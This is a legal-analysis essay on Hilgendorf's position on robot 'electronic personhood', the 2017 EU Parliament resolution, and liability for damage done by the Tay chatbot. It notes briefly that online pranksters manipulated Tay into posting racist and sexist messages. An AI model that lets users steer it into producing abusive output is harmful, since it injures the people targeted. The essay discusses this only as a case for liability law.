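# Eric Hilgendorf on electronic personhood and the European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution

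## What the European Parliament proposed in 2017, and Hilgendorf's part in the debate

Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law at the University of Würzburg, thinks a legislature could make robots themselves liable, as "electronic persons", for the damage they cause. But he thinks it would be better to widen strict liability, the duty to pay compensation even without being at fault. He takes this position in *Digitalisierung und Recht* (2018), the slides of a lecture in Munich. In *Kurze Beantwortung des Fragenkatalogs für das Fachgespräch* (2016), a written answer to a committee of the German parliament, he rules out criminal responsibility for machines because it clashes with the basic values of German criminal law.

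Electronic personhood is a proposed legal status under which a robot, as an "electronic person" or "e-person", would itself owe compensation for damage it causes. Hilgendorf quotes the proposal from *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution the European Parliament passed on 16 February 2017.

### A request to the Commission

In the European Union, the Commission drafts legislation, and Parliament amends it and votes on it. Parliament cannot normally introduce a bill, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it ask the Commission for one, as it did in the 2017 resolution. The Commission can refuse but must give its reasons, as the law firm CMS explains in *Do robots have rights?* Members wanted a proposal on the legal questions they could foresee for the next 10 to 15 years, along with guidelines and codes of conduct. Eleven paragraphs of the resolution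 deal with liability. Others cover drones, care robots, the training of surgeons, jobs and a possible European agency for robotics.

The European Parliament's procedure file, *Civil law rules on robotics*, records 451 votes in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions, while CMS reports 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. In both counts, votes in favour outnumbered votes against by more than three to one, but the vote was on the resolution as a whole, so neither count measures support for electronic persons.

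Members worried that existing law might fail for robots that learn from their own experience and so behave in ways nobody foresaw. In the recitals, the lettered reasons at the head of the text, they accepted that liability rules work where someone can trace a robot's act back to a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. They thought product liability, the manufacturer's duty to pay for damage from a defective product without proof of fault, was too narrow. Under the 1985 product liability directive, the victim still had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Members concluded that the traditional rules "will not suffice" where a robot takes autonomous decisions, since nobody could tell who has to pay. Lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where harm occurs and existing rules make no one answerable for it.

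That conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Two recitals earlier, the European Parliament had acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. If a statute makes the owner liable, everybody knows whom to sue, regardless of what the robot decided or how. So the gap exists only where legislators have not extended strict liability, and Hilgendorf recommends extending it.

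Parliament's list of characteristics of a "smart robot" included "at least a minor physical support". On a plain reading, this leaves out pure software, such as the chatbot Hilgendorf uses as his main example in the Munich lecture.

### Paragraph 59, point by point

In paragraph 59, Parliament asks the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" when it assesses the impact of a future law. It gives six examples, and the last, point (f), is the e-person.

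Point (a) is compulsory insurance for the categories of robot that need it. Producers or owners would have to buy cover, as car keepers do. Two paragraphs earlier, members had noted that motor insurance covers the acts and failures of human drivers, whereas insurance for robots would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible.

Point (b) concerns a compensation fund, a pool of money that pays victims when insurance does not cover the damage. Parliament wanted the fund to do more than this, but (b) does not name the further purpose. One possibility appears in point (c), under which manufacturers, programmers, owners or users would have limited liability, meaning a cap on what they can be made to pay, if they contribute to a fund or jointly take out insurance. In exchange for the cap, victims would get a dependable source of money. In paragraph 52, members insisted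 that a future law must not reduce compensation for damage other than property damage merely because a machine caused it, and point (e) mentions limits only for property damage. Together, these passages suggest that the cap would apply to property damage but not to personal injury.

Point (d) leaves open whether there would be one general fund for all smart autonomous robots or a separate fund for each category, and whether contributors would pay once, when the robot goes on the market, or regularly during its working life. Each robot would carry a registration number under point (e), linking it to its fund in a European register. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up the nature of the fund, the limits of its liability and the names of the contributors.

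Point (f) follows the earlier points and concerns a special legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members added that the status might "possibly" apply wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently.

Nothing in (a) to (e) depends on (f). If a registered robot is covered by insurance and a fund, a victim can already recover money from them. Electronic personhood would make the robot owe that money, instead of a human being or a company. *The legal issues of robotics*, on the robotics site Robohub, treats Parliament's electronic personhood as "purely functional", meant to make some machines easier to register, insure and manage. If that reading is right, going from (e) to (f) is a small change, and it is fair to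 ask what purpose it would serve.

Members were not proposing electronic personhood for the present. In paragraph 56 they wrote that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". In paragraph 53 they asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and what they called a risk management approach, which places liability on whoever is best able to reduce the risk and deal with the consequences, whether or not that person was negligent. Parliament was therefore also considering Hilgendorf's preferred tool, and as a more immediate option than electronic personhood.

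### From the draft to the final text

The Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robot law in 2015, and the group delivered a draft report on 31 May 2016. Mady Delvaux was the rapporteur, the member in charge of the text. According to Fortune (2016), the draft referred to "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations" and already contained the register and the linked funds. The adopted resolution gives electronic persons no rights and only one obligation, to make good damage. This is a large change, because unspecified rights raise questions about the moral standing of machines that a duty to make good damage does not.

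Members also changed a recital that had suggested considering strict liability as a starting point. In the final version they said only that it was right to begin with civil liability, and they left the choice of approach to the Commission.

VDMA, the German engineering association whose members include Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, objected early, telling Fortune that the proposals were too complicated and premature. *European civil law rules in robotics*, a European Parliament study that the committee itself had commissioned, rejected the e-person. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes the study's central passage, which calls it "an error" to treat something without life or consciousness as a person. According to the study, a new kind of person could revive the fear of artificial beings, unsettle Europe's humanist foundations and eventually demote humans to the rank of machines. Parliament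 kept the option despite these objections.

The point about life and consciousness is too broad as a legal argument, because European legal systems have long granted legal personhood to entities that are neither living nor conscious.

### What it means to be a person in law

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Humans have it, and so do companies. Suppose a driver for a German limited company backs the company's lorry into a shop window. The company owns the lorry and can owe the shopkeeper the price of the window. The shopkeeper can recover the money from the company's bank account, but normally not from the shareholders' private savings. Legislators gave companies personality because it makes trade easier, not because anyone thinks companies have feelings or dignity. Human managers sign a company's contracts and speak for it in court.

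If a delivery robot were an e-person and knocked down a cyclist, the cyclist would have a claim against the robot. But the robot has no savings and earns no wage, so the claim is worth nothing until somebody provides the robot with money. Hilgendorf recognised this in 2016, when he described the e-person as a machine to which the law assigns a sum of capital, for example through an insurance policy. The money would still come from people, through premiums or contributions. The company comparison also suggests a danger that he does not discuss there. An e-person with too little capital would protect its owner from the victim's claim, much as an underfunded company protects its shareholders from creditors.

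How much the status would involve is disputed. For the law professor Wendehorst (2020), legal personality would mean that a robot is itself bound by legal norms, has to guide its "behaviour" by them, and could become liable or even punishable. Parliament's e-person is more limited, with a duty to compensate but no mention of punishment. Its scope does extend beyond accidents, however. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, see a possible use for the e-person in contract law as well as in liability, because many transactions now take place without human involvement. Their example is high-frequency trading, where an algorithm makes the decisions. Parliament was addressing the same problem when it referred to robots that interact with third parties independently. Hilgendorf's remarks on the e-person are about damage.

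### Hilgendorf's work and what he has said

Hilgendorf came to robot law through product liability. He wrote his law dissertation on the criminal liability of producers, according to the Forschungsstelle RobotRecht's *Staff of the Forschungsstelle*. In 2010 he founded the Forschungsstelle, a research centre for robot law at Würzburg, and he later sat on the German government's ethics commission for automated driving, which reported in June 2017.

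Hilgendorf's centre contributed to the European debate before Parliament took it up. It worked on a green paper, a document meant to start a discussion about legislation, within euRobotics, a European coordination project for robotics research. The French technology lawyer Bensoussan (2015), in *Et si les robots recevaient une personnalité morale ?*, cites it as a "Suggestion for a green paper on legal issues in robotics" of 31 December 2012. In a short notice, *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013), the AI and Robot Law Research Centre in Würzburg wrote that it had helped to develop the proposals. Hilgendorf told an interviewer in July 2018 that his centre had co-written the paper and that the paper had contributed to the EU's legislative discussion in early 2017.

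Hilgendorf therefore took part in the debate as well as commenting on it, but it would be a mistake to call him the father of the e-person. Neither he nor the centre claims any particular passage of the green paper, and the idea had advocates elsewhere. In 2015 Bensoussan was arguing, as he said he had for almost three years, that a robot is neither a human nor an animal nor a mere thing and needs its own legal category.

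Hilgendorf's own statements on machine liability are mostly brief. Four of them matter most here:

- June 2016, a written answer for a hearing of the Bundestag's committee on the digital agenda. Hilgendorf favours a considerable expansion of strict liability for technical systems, and calls liability of the machines themselves, "as e-persons, so to speak", another way that the legislature is free to take. The hearing took place on 22 June, three weeks after the Delvaux draft.
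- 7 June 2018, the Munich lecture. In his slides Hilgendorf quotes point (f), answers an open letter against electronic persons, and closes with the ranking "e-person or (better)" wider strict liability. He dates the resolution to January 2017, the month in which the committee's report appeared.
- 18 July 2018, a newspaper interview about accidents and responsibility. He calls robots a new category of actors and asks whether anyone can hold them responsible, but does not bring up the e-person.
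- A later, undated interview with bidt, a Bavarian research institute on whose board he sits, from the time when the German transport ministry was preparing a law on largely automated cars.

Hilgendorf has written at greater length on related questions. His *Veröffentlichungsliste* (Hilgendorf, 2025) lists a 2012 essay on whether robots can act culpably, a two-page article of June 2016 on liability for the faults of autonomous systems, an October 2017 magazine piece, "Who is liable for my robot?" (in German), and a sixteen-page handbook chapter of 2019 on civil and criminal liability for damage by machines. None of these titles mentions the electronic person.

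In May 2017, less than three months after the vote in Strasbourg, Hilgendorf held a conference on technology law in Würzburg. In his introduction to the resulting volume, Hilgendorf and Feldle (2018), *Digitization and the Law*, he doesn't discuss the resolution or the e-person. He does mention the debate about strict liability for autonomous systems, and remarks that such liability has worked well for railways and cars. Susanne Beck, who edits the book series with him, wrote the chapter with "Electronic Personhood" in its title. The omission is weak evidence because the introduction is an eleven-page survey, but it fits the order of preference he stated before and after.

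Hilgendorf told bidt in the interview *Capturing the dynamics of digital transformation* that "No new subjects are being created here." He was talking about Paro, a robotic seal that purrs and feels warm, and he called it a dangerous mistake to take Paro for a sentient being. The sentence looks like a change of mind, but it is about what machines are. He could hold without contradiction that Paro feels nothing and that a legislature might make a machine a debtor, since a limited company isn't sentient either and can still owe money.

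## The Tay chatbot: who should pay for the damage

Hilgendorf applies the liability rules to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put online in spring 2016. Tay was supposed to learn from the people it chatted with. Fortune (2016) reported that pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, started offensive conversations with it, and within 24 hours it was posting racist and sexist messages of its own. Microsoft shut it down. Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who apologised, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not explain what the oversight was.

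Hilgendorf turned this into a liability case in his 2018 Munich lecture by adding an injury. Tay insults a person, P, who suffers a physical shock and has to go to hospital. A month later, he told the local newspaper Stadtanzeiger Nord (2018) a version in which the victim has a nervous breakdown instead. This small change matters legally because German law compensates injury to body or health far more readily than hurt feelings. A shock that puts someone in hospital is plainly an injury to health, whereas a breakdown is one only if it amounts to an illness.

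In his lecture, Hilgendorf divides responsibility into three parts: someone (A) is responsible under a rule (B) for some damage (C). Here C is P's injury, and the difficulty is finding a rule that makes someone responsible for it. Hilgendorf says civil liability has two aims, to compensate for damage and to decide who bears the risk of it. He notes that how risk is allocated can make innovation possible or prevent it, so who is held liable matters to companies like Microsoft as well as to P.

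### Fault liability

The general rule is section 823(1) of the German Civil Code. P has to show an act, an injury to a legally protected interest (here her health), a causal link between them, and intent or negligence. The act must also be unlawful, and the person who did it must be culpable, which rules out small children, for example.

Hilgendorf asked his audience who the relevant actors are, whether they meet these conditions, and whether P could enforce a judgment, but he left the answers off the slides. The pranksters are obvious candidates, since they corrupted Tay on purpose. But P would have trouble finding people who post anonymously on message boards, and they may have no money. Microsoft is easy to find and can pay, and Tay would not have insulted P if Microsoft had not released it. P would have to prove negligence, meaning that a careful developer would have foreseen this kind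 of manipulation and guarded against it. Lee's remark about an oversight helps her, but not every oversight is negligent. If nobody in the industry would have expected the attack in March 2016, Microsoft owes her nothing under this rule. Tay owes her nothing either, because it is not a legal person.

P's claim against Microsoft is therefore uncertain, though not hopeless. German courts ease the burden of proof for people injured by a defective product. Once the victim proves the defect, the manufacturer has to show that it was not negligent, but this helps P only if Tay was defective.

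### Strict liability

Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car pays for deaths, injuries and property damage that the car causes in operation, even if nobody made a mistake. Hilgendorf gives the usual reason, that whoever benefits from something should carry its risk. Applied to Tay, this principle suggests that Microsoft should pay, because it stood to gain from the conversations.

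But P cannot base a claim on a principle alone. Hilgendorf stresses that strict liability applies only in areas where the legislature has introduced it, and German legislators have not done so for chatbots. They tend to address one risk at a time. Even for e-scooters, an ordinary and well-understood danger, victims needed a statute. As late as July 2026, the Bundestag had before it a government bill to introduce keeper liability for them, as *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding, 2026) reported.

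*Autos verklagen?* (Gelowicz 2018), an article for the car industry, applies Tay's story to a future self-driving car that learns to accelerate at red lights. Hilgendorf asks who is liable if nobody programmed the car wrongly and it learned the bad behaviour after leaving the factory. That question is hard to settle between the keeper and the manufacturer. It is much easier for a pedestrian the car injures, because the keeper owes compensation under section 7 and must have insurance. P suffered from the same sort of bad learning but, unlike the pedestrian, has no one who must pay even without fault or a defect.

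A machine's autonomy does not rule out such a rule. Under section 833 of the Civil Code, the keeper of a pet dog pays if it bites someone, although the dog acts on its own and the keeper may have trained it well. The legal handbook *Künstliche Intelligenz und Robotik* (Ebers, Heinze et al., 2020) includes this liability for animals among the rules it discusses for users of intelligent systems.

### Product liability without a defect

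Under section 1 of the Product Liability Act of 1989, a manufacturer pays if a defect in its product kills or injures someone or damages private property. Section 2 defines a product as a movable thing or electricity, and it was long unclear whether this covers software that people only use online. In the lecture, Hilgendorf considers extending the definition to autonomous systems, or to especially complex or learning computer systems, which would shift liability to manufacturers. He notes that a difficulty would remain, because Tay had no defect ("kein Fehler bei Tay").

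This admission is awkward because the extension of section 2 is the only form of wider strict liability that Hilgendorf spells out on the slides. He counts product liability as strict because it requires no fault, but a manufacturer pays only if the product was defective, while a car's keeper pays because the car caused harm. If Tay had no defect, the wider strict liability that he calls better would help P only if it resembled the keeper's. His 2016 answer to the Bundestag leaves room for this, since he wrote that a suitable interpretation of product liability law might achieve the expansion but that new rules would probably be preferable.

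Hilgendorf does not explain on the slide why he thinks Tay had no defect. Presumably he means that Tay learned from its users, as Microsoft built it to do, and that the users supplied the abuse. The 1989 Act also exempts a manufacturer from liability if the product did not yet have the defect when it went on the market, and Tay was not abusive when Microsoft released it.

The opposite view seems at least as plausible. Under the Act, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people can reasonably expect, given the uses its manufacturer has to anticipate. Anyone who puts a chatbot on Twitter and lets strangers teach it must expect some of them to teach it abuse. On this view, the defect was Tay's openness to manipulation, which was there from the start. Hilgendorf himself told the Bundestag that self-learning algorithms pose special problems because people can manipulate them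 by shaping their surroundings, citing Tay as the example. But he wrote this three months after the event, so it proves little about what Microsoft should have known beforehand.

Lawyers disagreed about how far manufacturers should be liable for such behaviour. Markus Häuser of the law firm CMS, whom Gelowicz quotes, thought it wrong to give them unlimited liability for an intelligent machine's bad decisions, but he conceded that the law might need a more precise concept of defect for autonomous systems. The absence of a defect in Tay is perhaps best treated as an assumption of the hypothetical case. Some learning machines will injure people without being defective, whether or not Tay was one of them.

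### The two remedies, and where the money comes from

In his Bundestag answer, Hilgendorf supports wider strict liability by pointing to the good experience with it in road traffic, which he calls an indication that it would also work in other fields of high technology. It is little more than an indication, because cars differ from chatbots in three ways: cars have registered keepers, insurers have decades of accident figures for them, and one car's crash does not make other cars crash.

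Hilgendorf cites no such experience for the other remedy, an e-person with capital assigned to it. He adds that a welfare state probably cannot defend leaving victims with their losses just because nobody can attribute the damage to a human being or a company.

That last argument is a reason to compensate P, but it does not favour either remedy. It is also a German argument, while the proposal is European. Hilgendorf told Stadtanzeiger Nord that Germans have a great affinity for the idea of compensation, while in Italy, Spain or Britain it is normal to be left with a loss now and then. He said this in passing and gave no evidence, but if he is right, legislators in those countries might treat P's injury as bad luck. A welfare state can also help P by means other than liability. German health insurance would normally pay for her hospital treatment whoever was to blame, though not for her lost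 earnings and other costs.

Hilgendorf was already thinking about insurance in 2012. In an interview for The Local's *Do robot lawyers dream of electric briefs?*, he discussed a care robot that mistakes a patient's breathing problems for snoring and fails to call the doctor, so that the patient has a stroke. He pointed out that the machine has no assets of its own, and said he and his colleagues had considered whether the law could require insurance for autonomous machines. Insurers would then have to be willing to offer it. He also said "We don't need new laws", which is hard to reconcile with compulsory insurance, since that would require legislation. By 2016 he was recommending new rules.

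It remained unsettled whether insurers would sell the cover, and "insurability" comes first in the list of open questions in Hilgendorf's 2018 lecture. One reason for doubt appears in his Bundestag answer, where he warns that robots will exchange software through the cloud, so contaminated algorithms could spread around the world very quickly. He raised this as a security problem, but it is also a problem for insurers, who can price independent accidents much more easily than a thousand accidents with a single cause.

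A compensation fund could help where private insurers hold back, and the European Parliament listed one in paragraph 59 of its resolution. Hilgendorf does not assess a fund in the 2012 interview, the Bundestag answer, the Munich lecture or the 2018 interviews. Other lawyers treat it as a separate option. Ebers and colleagues list four possible reforms: strict liability for intelligent systems, liability for defects in them, a fund, and liability of the system itself (the e-person). Hilgendorf ranks two of these, putting strict liability above the e-person.

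### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Suppose P loses 50,000 euros in earnings and in costs that her health insurer does not cover. Microsoft stands for whoever runs the chatbot.

| Rule | What P receives | What P bears herself |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability, negligence proved | 50,000 euros from Microsoft | 0 |
| Fault liability, negligence not proved | 0 | 50,000 euros |
| Product liability, no defect | 0 | 50,000 euros |
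| Strict liability with sufficient insurance | 50,000 euros from the insurer | 0 |
| E-person holding 30,000 euros | 30,000 euros | 20,000 euros |
| The same e-person with a fund that covers shortfalls | 30,000 euros from the e-person and 20,000 from the fund | 0 |

If Tay injured a second person just as badly, the two victims would split the e-person's 30,000 euros and get 15,000 each. If P were the only victim and the e-person had 50,000 euros, or were insured for that amount, she would do as well as under insured strict liability. Her compensation therefore depends on how much money is available, not on whether Microsoft or the machine owes it.

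An e-person can weaken Microsoft's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose P is certain to suffer 50,000 euros in damage unless Microsoft installs a filter for 40,000 euros. Under strict liability without insurance, Microsoft installs the filter because it costs less than compensating P. But if Microsoft can lose only the 30,000 euros it has put into an e-person, the filter costs 10,000 euros more than it saves the company. A company that considers only its own costs will then leave the filter out, and P will bear 20,000 euros of damage that the filter would have prevented.

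Hilgendorf came close to this point in 2016, when he wrote that only appropriate standards of liability would motivate those involved to help protect networked systems from sabotage. He did not apply this to e-persons, but it may be the best argument for his ranking. Insurance also weakens the incentive, unless the insurer charges more for chatbots without a filter.

The premium is easy to work out if accidents are independent. If 1,000 operators run one chatbot each and there are two injuries like P's a year, claims come to 100,000 euros, or 100 euros per operator before the insurer's own costs. The premium is the same whether the policy is in the operator's name or the machine's. But if the chatbots share software and a single attack corrupts 200 of them, each of which injures one person, claims come to 10 million euros, against 100,000 euros in premiums. An insurer that feared this would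 limit its cover, charge far more or refuse to insure the chatbots. A fund with the same contributions would run out of money just as quickly, unless the state guaranteed it.

### Tay under the revised Product Liability Directive

Legislators have since taken up the part of Hilgendorf's suggestion about the definition of a product. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, including AI systems and cloud-based software. It does not matter that Tay was free, because Microsoft supplied it in the course of business. Injury now expressly includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so P could also claim in the newspaper version of the story if her breakdown was a condition that doctors recognise.

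The new rules on learning are the most important for Tay. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Microsoft would also find it harder to argue that Tay was harmless at first, because manufacturers cannot use that defence where the defect comes from software still under their control, and Microsoft controlled Tay until it switched the chatbot off. If Tay was defective, the pranksters' part does not reduce what Microsoft owes P. And if the technology is so complex that P has excessive difficulty in proving a defect, the court must presume one if she shows that it is likely.

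In the worked example, P still receives her 50,000 euros only if the court finds a defect. Hilgendorf's view that there was "no defect in Tay" would be much harder to defend under these rules than in 2018, but Microsoft could still argue that P's injury came from words, and the recitals exclude mere information from the concept of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the European Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice, in that case to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, did not make a newspaper a defective product. P could reply that a newspaper only prints what a columnist wrote, whereas Tay's software produced the insult. Her argument seems stronger, though a court might disagree.

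The new rules come ten years too late to apply to Tay. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction of 7 May 2026, moved the start by a day, so the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to bring their own law into line. The German government presented its bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave 8 October 2026 as the date of the vote, and a press release of that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the Bundestag had passed the law. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), it covers apps, software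 and AI systems from 9 December.

Germany could not have dropped the requirement of a defect from this law, because member states may not make the directive's rules stricter or looser unless it allows them to. They can still impose liability on other grounds. Germany could therefore pass a statute that makes whoever runs a chatbot liable in the way a car's keeper is, which would be closer to what Hilgendorf's example calls for.

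The European Commission also tried to improve fault liability. Its September 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did, but P would still have had to establish the fault. The proposal included neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance, although the European Parliament had requested both for high-risk systems in October 2020. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. To rely on Microsoft's negligence today, P would still have to sue under section 823(1).

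## The 2018 open letter against electronic persons and Hilgendorf's reply

Hilgendorf gave his Munich lecture on 7 June 2018, in the middle of a campaign against the electronic person. Nathalie Nevejans had started it that spring. She was a law lecturer at the University of Artois and sat on the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. She had written a 1,232-page treatise on robot law and ethics, as well as the 2016 study in which she advised Parliament's own committee to reject the e-person. In her call for signatures, *AI and Robotics* (2018), Nevejans explained that the European Commission was drafting its first communication on the subject and that she feared it might include legal personality for robots. She responded with an open letter to the Commission.

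In April, Gizmodo Australia counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, including the robotics professor Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), written by a signatory, reported 257 by 8 June. The signatories included lawyers, ethicists, industry leaders and health professionals.

The signatories did not oppose legislation. In the full text, reproduced in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, they called European rules on robotics useful for both safety and innovation, and they wanted those rules to focus on protecting users and third parties. But they did not say who should pay when a robot injures someone.

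### What the signatories argued

The letter's signatories accuse Parliament of justifying the e-person with the "incorrect affirmation that damage liability would be impossible to prove". They blame this mistake on an inflated view of what robots can do, a superficial understanding of self-learning, and science fiction. Parliament had not gone quite that far. Its members worried about proof and also about whom the law makes liable.

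The signatories then consider three existing models for a robot's legal status and reject them all. They argue that a status based on the natural person, meaning a human being, would give robots human rights such as dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, and so contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo Australia that this argument was circular, since it amounts to saying that human rights for robots would violate human rights. Parliament also never proposed the human model. The only obligation paragraph 59(f) would give robots is to make good any damage they cause.

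The signatories also reject the company as a model, because human beings represent and direct a company and nobody does this for a robot. This is an odd description of robots in 2018, since practically every robot had an owner or operator who could have signed papers for it.

Finally, they reject the trust, an arrangement best known from English law in which a trustee manages assets for someone else's benefit. They think it is too complex and would leave the liability question open. It would also still require a human trustee.

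The signatories reject the company model because no human stands behind a robot, and they reject the trust model partly because it would put a human there. The two objections could be combined into one argument, that a legal status for robots works only with a human behind the robot, and that a robot with a human behind it doesn't need the status. The signatories do not make this argument, though it would be better than either of theirs.

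### Hilgendorf's three objections

Hilgendorf summarised the letter on one slide and answered it on the next. He thinks the critics misjudge the liability problem, underestimate the legislature's power to shape the law, and overestimate what it means to grant the status. The slides contain only these headings, so the reasons given here are a reconstruction, mostly from his 2016 answer to the Bundestag.

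In 2016 Hilgendorf was concerned about damage that nobody can any longer attribute to a human being or a company. The Tay case shows how this can happen even when the facts are clear. Hilgendorf probably meant that the signatories had mistaken a gap in the rules for a problem of evidence. If so, he has a point, but it adds little support for the e-person, because strict liability would close the same gap.

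Hilgendorf also wrote in 2016 that the legislature can make machines liable. As a reply to the letter, this presumably means that legislators need not derive a new status from the human being, the company or the trust, and can simply list the duties it involves. He was writing for the Bundestag, though, and his objection is weaker for the EU, which has fewer powers over civil law. At a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, Sybe de Vries asked whether the EU had the competence to give robots legal personality at all. According to RENFORCE Blog, the power to harmonise national laws for the internal market might one day be used for this, but an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be difficult to achieve.

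In 2016 Hilgendorf described the status with the phrase "as e-persons, so to speak", as if the name were only a convenience. Assigning a sum of money to a machine does not give it dignity or a right to wages. Hilgendorf may have been objecting to the kind of argument made by the signatory who wrote the RENFORCE Blog post, which links responsibility and damage to human feeling and pain and holds that responsibility should bring certain rights with it. But companies pay damages without having feelings, and nobody concludes from this that they should have citizenship.

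Below the three objections, Hilgendorf added that the misunderstandings were "possibly representative", with a question mark and an exclamation mark. The Gizmodo Australia article gives him some support. Its author explains that the status would be a legal fiction like corporate personhood, without human rights, but then complains that it would diminish what it means to be a person. Of the four outside experts in the article, three discuss whether robots could deserve personhood, and one of these mentions voting rights. Only Kate Darling, a specialist in robot ethics, concentrates on liability. If people hear "person" and think of a human being even after someone has explained the difference, legislators have a practical reason to avoid the word. Hilgendorf lists social acceptance among the open questions at the end of the lecture, and it may be one reason he prefers strict liability, though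 he does not say so.

### Can a robot hold money without a human to represent it?

Suppose legislators assign 30,000 euros to a delivery robot and make it liable for damage, and a cyclist sues it. Somebody has to receive the claim, decide whether to contest it, instruct a lawyer and release the money. Even an AI system able to draft the defence could not legally file it until legislators gave it that power.

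The law already recognizes persons that need somebody else to act for them. A newborn baby can inherit a house, and the parents act for it. A German foundation has assets and a purpose but no owners or members, and a board acts for it. Legislators can therefore create a legal person that holds capital and has no owner, though they cannot easily do without somebody to act for it. The signatories were right about that, but they treated it as an obstacle when legislators could simply appoint the operator or the insurer. The law scholars Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020), in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, expect this kind of arrangement, with humans running AI as they now run companies.

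### What the status would add to insurance

The Commission's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies examined this question in its November 2019 report, using the example of a fully autonomous car. If the car itself were liable, victims would receive money only if someone insured it or gave it assets, and the experts asked who would do so. If the assets were too small, victims would seek compensation from whoever benefits from the car. If they were large enough to match existing liability and insurance, legal personality would be "a mere formality".

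This is a difficulty for Hilgendorf's third objection, because the less the status means, the less reason there is either to fear it or to create it.

Papakonstantinou and de Hert think electronic personhood would be useful. They point out that an AI system often reaches its users through a chain of contracts between companies in several countries. A victim would need expensive lawyers and technical experts to find out which company is liable. If the system were a "digital person", the victim would face one identifiable local entity. They call this advantage proximity. They also see an advantage in flexibility, because tax, employment and competition law could each have their own rules for digital persons, as they do for companies.

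Proximity would be valuable, but insurance can provide it too. In Germany, someone injured by a car can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without knowing who wrote the car's software. Insurance is less of a substitute for flexibility, and a limited legal status might be useful for contracts that an AI system concludes by itself. But Hilgendorf had in mind compensating accident victims, which is a different purpose.

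### Whether manufacturers would escape liability

Gizmodo Australia reported that the signatories were worried about manufacturers and owners avoiding liability. The letter does not make this argument, though it is more serious than the ones it does make. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018), the law professor Gerhard Wagner treats legal personality as a functional concept that does not depend on biological, intellectual or ethical properties. He focuses on its effect, arguing that recognising robots as separate entities "would shield manufacturers and users against liability". Hilgendorf's reply to the letter does not address this objection. Wagner can agree that legislators are free to create the status and that it would give robots no dignity, and still object to it.

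How far electronic personhood would shield manufacturers depends on the drafting. Parliament did not specify in point (f) whether the robot's duty to pay would replace the manufacturer's or add to it. If the manufacturer stays liable, the victim merely gains a second debtor. If the manufacturer is no longer liable, it has less reason to prevent harm, as Microsoft would with the filter in the Tay example. Darling made the same complaint about incentives and added that cats also make autonomous decisions, but nobody holds them legally responsible.

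The Expert Group assumed that giving an e-person its own funds would effectively cap liability. Experience with companies led the experts to predict that victims would try to get around the cap by suing the people or firms behind the robot, which they called "piercing the electronic veil". Courts would then have to decide which human or company was responsible, even though the main attraction of the e-person was that victims would not have to face that question.

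Owners can already limit their risk without a new legal status. In Germany, an owner can set up a limited company with 25,000 euros of share capital and let it own and run the robot. A manufacturer cannot avoid product liability so easily, because it is liable for having made the robot, whoever owns it. If an e-person's liability replaced the manufacturer's, manufacturers would therefore gain a protection that owners do not need, and victims would have no reason to want the change.

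Papakonstantinou and de Hert argue that legal personality would increase liability. But they concede that some people might use it to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations, and that legislators should perhaps rule it out in those areas. Excluding cars would be a very large exception to a proposal about accidents.

Hilgendorf would probably answer Wagner that legislators would have to assign a machine enough capital to cover the damage, since in 2016 he wanted that capital to be appropriate. This would protect victims, and it would also bring him back to the formality the Expert Group described.

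### "No new subjects"

In an interview with bidt, probably from 2020 or 2021, Hilgendorf said that robots are not new subjects and that treating them as such is a "dangerous mistake". This does not conflict with his openness to the e-person, which is a legal status and not a claim about what robots are. He could even have used the remark against the signatories, whose fear of robot dignity depends on confusing the two.

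He also told bidt that, since robots at least look like subjects, one has to examine whether the law needs adapting or whether "certain legal policy advances have to be criticised as errors". He did not name any such advances. The e-person is an obvious candidate, and if he meant it, he had become more critical of it since 2018, when he ranked it second but did not call it an error.

He also told bidt that existing rules are often sufficient and that German civil liability law is very broad. This is weak evidence that his position changed, because he had praised German law in similar terms in the 2016 document where he offered the e-person as an option.

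### How EU bodies answered

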